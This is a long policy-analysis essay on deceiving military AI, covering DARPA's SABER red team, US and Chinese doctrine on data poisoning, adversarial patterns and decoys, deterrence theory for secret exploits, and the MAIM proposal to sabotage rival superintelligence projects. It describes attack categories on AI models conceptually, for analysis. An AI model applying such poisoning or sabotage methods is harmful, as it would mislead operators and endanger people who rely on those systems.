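American forces therefore have a stronger reason than most to prepare their models in advance for new patterns. They could also test likely updates before a war. Neither measure would help much against a deception that nobody had thought of.

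### Testing systems that are already in service

DARPA's GARD programme developed defences for machine-learning models. A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out how an enemy could defeat AI that the armed forces already use. SABER is assembling a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems as an enemy would. AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, reports that the programme should last about two years, with three quarters of that time used to build the team and its tools and carry out assessments.

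Because the team has to work on site, its tests are more realistic than most academic ones. When potential contractors asked about language models, DARPA (2025) replied that the focus was on discriminative models, the broad type that includes classifiers. SABER should therefore be directly relevant to weapons that recognise vehicles, and much less relevant to AI that drafts plans or advises commanders.

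In slides presented to bidders, DARPA (2025) describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "unknown". Researchers have demonstrated data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft, but DARPA notes that they usually did so in simulations or under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. It adds that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in an operational setting. This lack of evidence is limited to attacks on trained models, since decoys and jamming have long been used in combat.

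Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to test AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use. He was especially concerned about enemies who combine several methods of attack. Testing each method separately would not show, for example, how a drone performs when jamming forces it to rely on its camera just as it approaches a painted dummy.

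Bastian's statement can be true even though a directive has required tests against adaptive adversaries since at least 2023. A developer can test a weapon before delivery against the decoys it expects, while Bastian was describing attacks on systems that units already have. "AI-enabled battlefield systems" also covers much more than weapons, and a programme manager has a reason to stress the gap that the programme is meant to fill. Even so, the United States evidently put AI into military service before it had a good way to find out how an enemy could fool it. This is some of the clearest official evidence that uncertainty about deception did not hold back fielding.

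Congress may tighten the rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the Pentagon's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help the armed forces notice a deception sooner. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

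Another part of the draft would require ways for a person to intervene, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. A drone that has lost its radio link can't easily provide either. If the Pentagon read the requirement as applying throughout the flight, it would favour drones with a link that the enemy cannot jam, such as a fibre-optic cable. If operators only needed a chance to cancel the attack before the link fails, the requirement would hardly change what the Pentagon buys.

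The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of making sure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

A smaller test office could matter because it takes many trials to rule out a rare failure. Suppose officials will accept a weapon only if decoys lead it to attack civilians or friendly troops in less than 1% of its attacks. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need 299 trial attacks without such a failure, since 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 5%. If they could run only 100 and saw no failures, they could rule out only rates above about 3%. These figures cover one kind of decoy in one setting and assume independent trials. The armed services also run their own tests, and Congress can reject the request, so a two-thirds cut in the office's budget would not necessarily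 reduce testing by two-thirds.

### Faster adoption with stronger assurances

The June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires robustness, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Read strictly, this definition would cover out-of-distribution inputs.

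A still more ambitious clause directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Smoke, jamming or a good decoy can degrade any weapon that uses a camera or a radio, so no such weapon could meet that standard literally. The clause includes contracts as one means of meeting it, so it was probably aimed largely at suppliers who might switch off or restrict their products.

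The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and calls for a dedicated AI test range if Congress provides the money. These measures could fill some of the gap that Bastian described. However, the periods for adopting new models and developing tests overlap, and the memorandum does not require agencies to wait for the tests before adopting the models.

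The directive allows the senior review to be waived for urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason for it, the weapon it covers and how long it will last. These notices would be unusually direct evidence of how often urgency outweighs caution. But the provision allows a classified annex, so the most revealing details may never become public.

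### New commands and more money

While these rules were under discussion, the Pentagon was reorganising itself to field drones faster. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each of the armed services is to set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

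An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time. Hegseth named the project to set up the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. He compared the longbow to cheap drones that defeat expensive weapons.

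Low cost is a partial answer to deception, whether or not planners think of it that way. If decoys lowered the hit rate of a $6,000 drone (the reported price of Ukraine's Hornet) from, say, 30% to 20%, the cost per hit would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, still a small fraction of the price of a tank. For a $1 million missile, the same drop would add about $1.7 million to the cost per hit. A force that buys cheap drones in bulk can therefore tolerate more deception, as long as the drones that go astray don't hit the wrong people.

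Congress also wants the Pentagon to move faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the Pentagon. It lists drone and counter-drone technology among the areas that share roughly $92 billion above the president's discretionary request. The committee complains that the Pentagon buys innovative technologies at a "lagging pace" and is slow to apply lessons from recent wars.

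The $92 billion also covers munitions, missile defence, shipbuilding and much else, so it does not show how much is spent on autonomous weapons. Even an exact figure would be little help in identifying motives, because a drone budget can grow in response to jamming, rivalry with China or low prices. The new commands and the committee's priorities show that known weaknesses have not stopped the expansion, but they are poor evidence that those weaknesses caused it.

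### Weapons that can do more than their operators allow

Some weapons can act with less human control than their users allow, which is the strongest sign of caution in American practice. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but people mostly piloted them until the final dive. Just Security argues that such restraint often comes from remaining technical limits, and lists hacking and unintended attacks among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

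Fear of deception could partly explain that restraint, but law, training and unfamiliarity would produce the same pattern. Separating these causes would require the advice that officials received when they chose how to operate each weapon. Enemy decoys might appear in that advice as one risk among several.

Just Security also infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. This inference goes further than the text, which bans no type of weapon, sets out a route to approval and does not require the Pentagon to announce approvals. Reported projects such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually need approval.

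The directive, the presidential memorandum and the memo on the new command do not mention any weapon that the Pentagon delayed or cancelled because an enemy could deceive it. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because such documents would rarely mention one. The directive directs the armed services to support only designs that are technically feasible and meet its standards, so if decoys fooled a design too easily, a service could reject it long before it reached senior officials. The record would then be an internal test report, which the service would have good reason to keep secret from anyone who might copy the decoy. Secrecy also conceals successful fixes, since publishing one would help an enemy work around it.

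### China's doctrine of attacking an enemy's AI

Chinese writers are more open about their plans to deceive other countries' machines. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides counter-AI into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI.

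Attacks on data change what a system learns or senses. They include corrupted training examples, as well as coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model reaches its answers, for instance with specially designed inputs or manoeuvres that do not fit the patterns it has learned. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres and communication links to floods of electromagnetic noise that overload an enemy's computers so they cannot process real signals.

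A drone that recognises trucks with its own processor doesn't need a distant data centre during its attack, so striking the centre would do little to stop it. Losing the centre would be more serious for a headquarters that combines reports from many sensors. False heat and radar signatures could mislead both.

The evidence for the methods is also uneven. Chaff, dummies and jamming have worked in combat, but DARPA knew of no practical demonstration of adversarial attacks on AI in an operational setting. A doctrine that lists them together may make the newer methods look more mature than they are. The newspaper articles and academic studies show what Chinese military writers think is worth teaching, not what troops have been ordered to do, and *PLA Daily* has reason to present the army as well prepared.

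### Decoys at Zhurihe and in training

An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, is the best evidence that the PLA practises what its writers recommend. The Red force's commander had set out decoy guns and what the commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. One night, the Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at the decoys, and its shots gave away its own guns' positions. Blue appeared to be destroying Red's artillery in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the action and revealed that it had already lost more than half of its firing units.

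Israel gained a similar double advantage in the Bekaa Valley in 1982, when its drones made Syrian crews waste missiles and reveal their batteries. At Zhurihe, however, controllers ruled on simulated losses, and an army is more likely to publicise an exercise in which a clever plan worked. Defense One does not report how many decoys were used or how many shots they drew.

The account also does not separate the AI's mistakes from those of the people using it. Blue's officers presumably saw the targets and ordered the fire, and good dummy guns might have fooled them without any AI. The PLA would have to repeat the exercise with the same decoys against a Blue force that picked its targets without AI to find out how much the software contributed. Still, the decoys fooled Blue even though it had AI, which counts against relying on software to catch what people miss.

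The PLA trains its forces to see through deception as well. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and pilots had to pick out the real ones. A Chinese study from 2024 proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. The German navy faced a similar problem with its homing torpedo, and responded with an improved torpedo rather than giving up on homing. Both Chinese examples suggest a similar response, in which development continues while training and design adapt to deception.

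Chinese companies sell products for deception and for testing models against it. JX Gauss advertises inflatable, full-size decoys of radar vehicles with moving parts, and Huaqin Technology offers camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras. RealAI sells software that automatically generates inputs intended to fool a model and tests how well the model withstands them. The companies' catalogues are evidence that they expect customers, but not that the PLA has bought anything, and some of the software seems to be aimed at civilian users.

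### Chinese worries about trusting AI

*PLA Daily* has also warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It recommends putting deception into simulations and holding wargames in which officers work with AI, so that they practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Instructors can then see when an officer overrides a wrong recommendation and ask why. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between the operator and the machine, which seems to mean that the operator's understanding of a situation and the machine's representation of it should be compatible.

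According to Defense One, the PLA's basic position is still that people should stay in charge. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei called for tight limits on AI in war and insisted that people keep authority over life and death. Such statements may reflect real doubts about AI, but they also suit the PLA's desire to look responsible abroad and keep its commanders under firm control. As in the United States, it is impossible to tell from a public commitment to human control how much a particular weapon is allowed to do on its own once it loses contact with its operator.

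The training is easier to connect to deception because its scenarios deliberately include it. It would give officers practice against an opponent trying to mislead the AI, which the West Point cadets lacked in their experiment. But officers who see decoys fool the AI too often may start to reject its correct warnings as well. A useful exercise would therefore also include many cases in which the AI is right, and would score officers on how well they tell these from its errors.

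## Theory of deterrence: can the ability to fool an enemy's AI prevent an attack?

Chinese military writers openly discuss how to deceive an enemy's AI, but an army that wants a particular trick to work in war has good reason to keep it secret. This makes the trick hard to use for deterrence. An attacker that doesn't know its drones will miss has no reason to call off the attack. If the defender reveals the trick, the attacker may fix the drones and attack anyway.

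Most research on this problem concerns hacking, submarines and stealth aircraft. It applies reasonably well to battlefield AI, because many ways of fooling a classifier also stop working once the enemy knows about them. But it consists of theory and a few Cold War cases. There is no well-documented case of a government calling off an attack for fear that the enemy could fool its AI, though such a decision would probably stay secret.

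### Why a hidden trick does not deter

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Green and Long use the term "clandestine capability" for a military advantage that may disappear once the enemy learns of it. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a way of hacking a missile may not. They compare the problem to *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but tells nobody. When the Soviet ambassador reveals the machine, an American general dismisses it as a trick. A state that merely claims to have a secret advantage can expect the same response.

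A state would like to show its rival that it would win, but the rival can't credibly promise not to use the information to protect itself. Japan, for example, could not have warned the United States about Pearl Harbor without giving it the chance to disperse its fleet. The problem is extreme in hacking, where *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls it the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a patch followed within weeks of its discovery. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about them did little to help a rival stop them.

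A defence can stop an attack whether or not the attacker expected it, but deterrence requires the attacker to expect failure or punishment. Deception requires the attacker to believe something false, and usually fails if the attacker learns the truth. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that hacking is much better for "winning" than for "warning", and the same should be true of a secret pattern that makes a classifier overlook tanks.

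### How a secret advantage can lead to war

A secret way to fool an enemy's AI may even make war more likely. Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that secret cyber operations can narrow or eliminate the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects war to be worth 50 − 10 = 40. Any division of the territory that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

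One country then secretly finds a way to blind the other's drones, which raises its chance of winning to 80%. It now expects 70 from a war, while its rival, unaware of the trick, still expects 40. No division of 100 can give both countries what they expect from a war, because those amounts add up to 110. If the rival knew about the trick and could not fix it, it would expect only 10 from a war, and the two could settle again, on worse terms for the rival.

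Settlement becomes impossible when the two sides' expectations differ by more than the combined cost of the war. A trick that raised the chance of winning to only 65% would still leave room for a deal. A nuclear war would cost so much that, by this calculation alone, a secret advantage would seldom rule out a deal. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about nuclear crises for a different reason. Leaders in these crises compete by raising the risk of war until somebody backs down, and a leader who doesn't know that an enemy has disabled their own country's weapons may go too far. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this added risk very small, but important because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

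Their analysis of a hacked nuclear command system also distinguishes between what the enemy has done and what the target notices.

| What the target notices | Enemy has not compromised the system | Enemy has compromised the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A problem it can't fix | It may give in to a bluff, or strike early | It may give in, or strike early |
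| A problem it fixes | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

The "not compromised" column may matter more for battlefield AI than for nuclear command. Since operators often can't tell why a drone missed, an army could easily conclude, wrongly, that an enemy had found a way to fool its drones. Even if the army gave in, the concession might not last. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a country can abandon a bargain once it has repaired the weakness that forced it to agree.

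### When revealing a trick is worth the loss

A state that hides a trick does better if war comes, and a state that reveals it may make war less likely. Let *C* be the cost of a war without the trick, *S* the amount that the trick would save, and *r* the share of that saving that survives disclosure. If the risk of war is *p* while the trick is hidden and *q* after the state reveals it, revealing it pays when

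*q*(*C* − *rS*) < *p*(*C* − *S*).

Suppose that a war would cause a loss of 100, that the secret trick would reduce that loss by 40, that the reduction would be only 10 if the trick were disclosed, and that the risk of war is 10%. If the trick stays secret, the expected loss is 10% of 60, or 6. After disclosure, a war would cause a loss of 90, so revealing the trick lowers the expected loss only if the risk of war falls below 6/90, or about 6.7%. Disclosure would have to prevent more than a third of the wars that would otherwise happen.

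| Change to the example | Risk must fall below | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 33% |
| The trick would save 80 instead of 40 | 2.5% | 75% |
| The trick has only an even chance of working | 8.4% | 16% |
| Nine tenths of the saving survives disclosure | 9.4% | 6% |
| Spies have an even chance of exposing the trick anyway | 8.3% | 17% |

The more effective a fragile trick is, the more reason a state has to hide it. This makes deterrence harder, because the most effective tricks are also the ones that would most impress an enemy. Revealing a trick makes sense only if it reduces the risk of war by enough, and the reduction needed doesn't depend on the initial risk, so a dangerous rivalry is not in itself a reason to disclose.

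The example assumes that a hidden trick leaves the risk of war unchanged. But in Schneider and colleagues' wargame, only teams with a secret exploit used nuclear weapons, and players trusted their exploits too much. If a hidden trick made a government bold enough to raise the risk from 10% to more than 16.7%, the expected loss would exceed 10, and the government would be better off without the trick.

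Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job, and if it expects the enemy to respond slowly or badly. Each condition increases the share of the saving that remains after disclosure.

Their earlier article gives an example from each end of the range. CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, was valuable and seemed fairly easy to counter, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, to expose Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it slow and expensive to change its communications system. The United States gained politically from the disclosure, but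 this was not a case of deterring an attack.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on when a state does it. On International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long argued that revealing a capability in a crisis often delays the enemy by only a few years, because it can back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute. Long sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, to influence what a rival builds. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* presents a more favorable view of doing so in a crisis, and suggests that a state might reveal a capability instead of taking military action or to reduce the risk of brinkmanship. A delay of a few years can be worthwhile, but if an enemy can fix its classifier in two weeks, the delay may end before the crisis does.

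### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state can choose a middle course between complete secrecy and complete disclosure. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) reviews Green and Long's work and suggests revealing what a force can do while hiding the technical details of how it does it.

In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it misleading information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, although it thought that what the Soviets had learned might be helping them focus their research. Secrecy may be only part of the reason, since stealth aircraft are hard to detect even for engineers who understand them.

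Hiding the method would probably be harder with a classifier. An army that sees its drones fly past a column of tanks at an exercise knows that something about the tanks misled them. It can photograph the tanks, test its model on the pictures and retrain it without understanding why the pattern on the tanks worked. A defender could publish how often its deception works instead of demonstrating it, but the enemy would have little reason to believe the figure.

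A state can also give up one trick to convince a rival that it has others. An article in War on the Rocks describes a challenger that privately tells a rival government about an undiscovered flaw in the rival's computer system. The rival can confirm the flaw and infer that the challenger probably knows of others at least as damaging.

Demonstrating a misleading pattern to deter an attack might work better against AI than against ordinary software. Fixing a software bug removes it, but retraining a model to recognise one misleading pattern does not guarantee that it will resist the next. The defender could therefore reveal one pattern without losing much of its ability to deceive the model. However, the defender may have tested the pattern only on a substitute for the enemy's model, and if it fails on the real one, the demonstration will reassure the enemy.

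Keeping a trick secret makes it hard to test. Holmes warns that a weapon kept so secret that nobody can practise with it under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. A government could therefore rely on a trick that it wrongly believes will fool its enemy.

### General doubt about whether AI will work

A defender might not need to reveal any trick to deter an attacker that already doubts its own AI. The attacker has good reason for doubt, since no widely used machine-learning algorithm has been proven secure.

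In her report for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity". NATO would show that its forces could withstand interference, but hide how its most sensitive AI systems work, so that an enemy could not judge what it stood to lose by attacking them. It would also warn of serious consequences for interference without saying exactly what would trigger them.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that "ambiguity does not deter." A vague threat to hack an enemy looks the same as a bluff, so the enemy has little reason to believe it. But they accept that a weak state can use ambiguity to pass for a stronger one, and that a reputation for skilful hacking may discourage some challenges.

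The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kunertova mainly wants to protect NATO's AI, while Gartzke and Lindsay are writing about threats to attack someone else's. An attacker can also learn to doubt its AI from its own tests, without relying on the defender's claims. But keeping a model's design secret may add little protection. In the RAND test on thumbnail pictures, someone trying to fool the model without knowing anything about it did almost as much damage as someone who had stolen it.

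Doubt also has to be strong enough to change the decision. Suppose an attacker values victory at 100 and defeat at -100, so attacking is worthwhile whenever it estimates its chance of winning at above 50%. Doubt about its drones would prevent the attack if it lowered that estimate from 55% to 45%, but not from 80% to 65%. Uncertainty that doesn't lower the average estimate would deter only an unusually cautious leader. If the attacker thinks its chance is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, the average is still 70%. General doubt is therefore most likely to deter an attack that would otherwise be barely worthwhile.

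An attacker that distrusts its self-guided drones may also be able to use artillery, piloted drones or more soldiers instead. Deception then discourages the use of AI without preventing the war. In what is probably the nearest historical test, Britain and Germany both held back from using Window at first, but neither gave up bombing.

Ambiguity can also be dangerous. Schneider argues that when a nuclear network is so complex that the effects of a cyberattack are uncertain, an enemy has less incentive to escalate deliberately, but the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation rises. Kunertova sees a related problem and wants NATO to be able to distinguish foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction. Otherwise, an alliance that had warned of serious consequences for interference might mistake a fault in its own software for interference and blame an enemy.

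### Weaknesses that are slow to fix

An enemy that knows about its own weakness can still be deterred if it can't fix the weakness soon. Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States kept its success secret, because the tracking gave it a unique warning of Soviet intentions and the Soviet Union seemed able to counter it. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy officer, then gave the secret away. The Soviet navy developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

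By the 1980s American officials spoke much more openly about their renewed ability to find Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter ones, even if it knew how the Americans were finding them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning an American industrial advantage too great to overcome.

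Long considers this disclosure fairly effective, but it is hard to know how much it changed. Holmes attributes the submarines' move closer to home partly to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, which longer-range missiles made easier to act on. The disclosure was also meant to influence a long military competition, so the case does not show that it prevented an attack.

Engineers can fix many weaknesses in AI by retraining the model, which is easier than making a noisy submarine quiet. Weaknesses in sensors last longer. An army with a large stock of drones that carry only a cheap daylight camera can't quickly fit them all with thermal cameras, so a decoy that looks real on a daylight camera might keep working long after the army learns of it.

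The war in Ukraine, however, suggests that such vulnerabilities may not deter attacks. Neither army could quickly fix its drones' vulnerability to jamming, yet both kept attacking. That war had already begun, and a government deciding whether to start one might be more cautious. Even so, a vulnerability that takes a long time to fix could lead that government either to abandon its attack or only to postpone it until the fix is ready.

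### Decoys that still work when the enemy knows about them

Large numbers of decoys come closest to solving the disclosure problem. The attacker can know that most of the objects it sees are decoys without knowing which ones, so the defender can announce the decoys, and even display some, without losing their protection.

Suppose a country hides ten missile launchers among 90 decoys, and an attacker has 50 missiles, each of which destroys whatever it hits. If the attacker can't tell the objects apart, it will destroy five launchers on average. Its chance of destroying all ten is only about one in 1,700. Even with 90 missiles, that chance would be about one in three.

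Decoys are much better at deterring an attacker who must destroy every target than one who is content with partial success. A state planning to disarm a nuclear rival can't accept even one surviving launcher, whereas an army hunting supply trucks can let some escape and would simply tolerate wasting some effort on decoys.

Clark's *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More* proposes using small uncrewed vehicles to imitate the sounds of American submarines, while others carry noisemakers to obscure both the real submarines and the imitations. An enemy that knew about the plan would still not know which sounds to follow.

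The protection depends on the decoys' quality. If the attacker's sensors could rule out 80% of the decoys without ever rejecting a real launcher, only 28 possible targets would remain, and 50 missiles would be more than enough. The attacker would have good reason to keep such a sensor secret, so the defender would wrongly believe itself safe, and the commitment problem would return with the roles reversed. A defender that displays its decoys should therefore probably show how many it has, but not exactly how they appear to radar and heat sensors.

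### Threatening the development of AI

A state could also threaten to stop its rival from building a powerful AI system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They focus on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a state expecting sabotage has less reason to try.

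A rival would begin by spying, then secretly degrade the model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. It could then escalate to missile strikes and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe such attacks are already feasible enough to make MAIM the default situation between AI superpowers.

The upper part of this ladder largely avoids the problem of secrecy, because a data centre that a missile can destroy is still vulnerable after the rival has pointed this out. Its owner could bury it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers, insiders and sabotage during construction would remain threats.

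Secret sabotage, like any other hidden trick, can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making each side's readiness to attack common knowledge, but it also recommends more cyberattacks that developers could mistake for ordinary training failures. If they do, the attack may delay the project, but it won't show their government that a rival is willing to stop it. A government could announce that it had such methods without describing them, but it would then be relying on its rival's general doubt.

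A large enough prize might also make the attempt worthwhile despite the threat. Suppose a project costs 100 and success would be worth 1,000. The project is worth trying unless sabotage would stop it more than 90% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that rivals could also threaten assets unrelated to AI. If sabotage came with a further penalty of 800, it would need to succeed only half the time to deter the project. But carrying out that penalty could start a war, and the developer may doubt that its rival would take the risk.

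It would also be difficult to decide when to attack. A rival might act too early and destroy an ordinary commercial service, or wait too long and face a finished system. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project complied with agreed limits, an idea they admit is speculative. Such inspections might also help if training could be done at smaller sites instead of a few large data centres, but inspectors would first have to find those sites.

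The danger of misunderstanding is harder to remove. A government might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes explaining the escalation ladder in advance and building data centres far from cities, which could limit the damage. It also proposes agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, so such an agreement might not last. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM only "potentially stable" and do not expect the standoff to continue for decades.

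MAIM plausibly explains why a government might hesitate to race for superintelligence, but it has little bearing on whether decoys can deter a drone attack. The sabotage it describes targets a few huge training projects. The small models that recognise trucks in Ukraine don't depend on a giant data centre, so sabotage could stop every attempt to build superintelligence without affecting these models.

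Sabotaging a project also carries a greater risk of escalation than deception does. Russia can put tyres on its bombers or stripes on its trucks without touching another country's property, but damaging a rival's data centre in peacetime is an attack on its territory, even if nobody dies.

Data poisoning has features of both, because an enemy would sabotage the training data in peacetime to mislead a weapon in war. The enemy could not prevent that war by revealing the sabotage, because the weapon's owner could then remove the corrupted data and retrain the model.

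## Theory of arms races: does mutual vulnerability to deception calm or feed competition?

A decoy that protects one country's missiles can also lead its rival to build more missiles or better sensors. The longest record of this kind of competition comes from missile defence. Since the late 1950s the United States and Russia have each had to guess whether their decoys would fool the other's radars, with no way to be sure short of a nuclear war.

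### Warheads, balloons and the 1972 treaty

A long-range missile releases its warheads in space, where there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. Engineers can make the balloon look like a warhead, or put the warhead inside a balloon to make it look like a decoy. When they re-enter the atmosphere, air slows the balloons more than the warheads and reveals which are which, but by then the defence has very little time left.

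*Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems* (1968), a *Scientific American* article by the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, argued that an attacker could defeat the planned American defence with decoys and similar devices. Time's *THE ABM* reported that in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Bethe mainly criticised Spartan, an interceptor meant to work in space. But he accepted the use of Sprint, a short-range interceptor, to protect missile sites.

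The prospect of decoys did not stop either superpower from wanting a missile defence. In its *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon that the Soviet Union was building defences around its cities, and that the United States was rushing decoys and other aids into service to get its missiles past them. The task force still saw a need for an American defence.

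In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited missile defences. The decoy argument probably made these defences easier to give up, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* credits public opposition to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs, which did not depend on the decoy argument. After the United States left the treaty in 2002, it deployed interceptors against small attacks, such as one from North Korea, although the dispute over decoys was still unresolved.

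### Ten warheads and ninety decoys

If ten warheads travel with nine decoys each, recognising 80% of the decoys cuts the number of possible targets from 100 to 28, just as it did for the hidden launchers. The defence can then stop them all with 28 interceptors that never miss. In general, *W* warheads with *d* decoys each leave

*W*[1 + *d*(1 − *r*)]

objects to intercept, where *r* is the share of decoys that the defence recognises.

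The table assumes nine decoys per warhead and 28 perfect interceptors. The last column shows how many warheads an attacker needs for an average of at least five to get through.

| Decoys recognised | Objects left from ten warheads | Warheads that get through, out of ten | Warheads needed for five to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 50% | 55 | 4.9 | 11 |
| 80% | 28 | 0 | 15 |
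| 90% | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 10 | 0 | 33 |

An attacker that knows the recognition rate can build only as many warheads as it needs. One that doesn't know the rate, and must not fail, will assume that its decoys are useless and plan for 33 warheads. If the defender assumes that the decoys work perfectly, it needs 330 interceptors against those 33 warheads. The attacker, still assuming that its decoys are useless, then needs 335 warheads. Out of caution, both sides keep building even if the true recognition rate is 80% throughout. Stability therefore depends on how sure each side is of the rate as well as on the rate itself.

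The defence can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warhead. If it had a 5% chance of dismissing each real warhead, and the errors were independent, its chance of engaging all ten would be 60%.

### Why doubt about decoys led to more warheads

The United States behaved much like the cautious attacker in this example. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, by 1978 the country had spent more than $1.9 billion on its main programme for getting warheads past defences, with mixed results. Early chaff for the Minuteman missile did not fully hide the warhead. The Navy spent nearly three years on a package for its Polaris missile, but the chaff and jammers were designed for the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for the Soviet radars to see. Planners never trusted such devices enough to cut the number of missiles.

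The Air Force's engineers came to prefer putting several warheads on each missile. An extra warhead cost about as much as a good decoy, and recognising it did not help the enemy, because it was real. In 1969 the Air Force concluded that an attack with warheads alone was "the least risky approach" against a sophisticated defence. Peace Magazine likewise attributes multiple warheads to fear of missile defences, although planners also wanted them to hit more targets.

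Putting several warheads on each missile made a crisis more dangerous because it gave each side more to gain by firing first. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses two warheads to destroy one if each missile carries a single warhead, but two to destroy three if each carries three, as the American Minuteman III did.

CSIS uses this history to argue that good decoys are much harder to build than critics of missile defence claim. It points out that American-made defences in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. This is useful evidence about shorter-range missiles, but defenders in Ukraine don't have to tell warheads from balloons in space. CSIS also argues more generally that a defender can update its recognition software in secret, so an attacker may not know that a decoy it spent years developing no longer works. Software that learns from data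 could add to the attacker's uncertainty.

### Golden Dome

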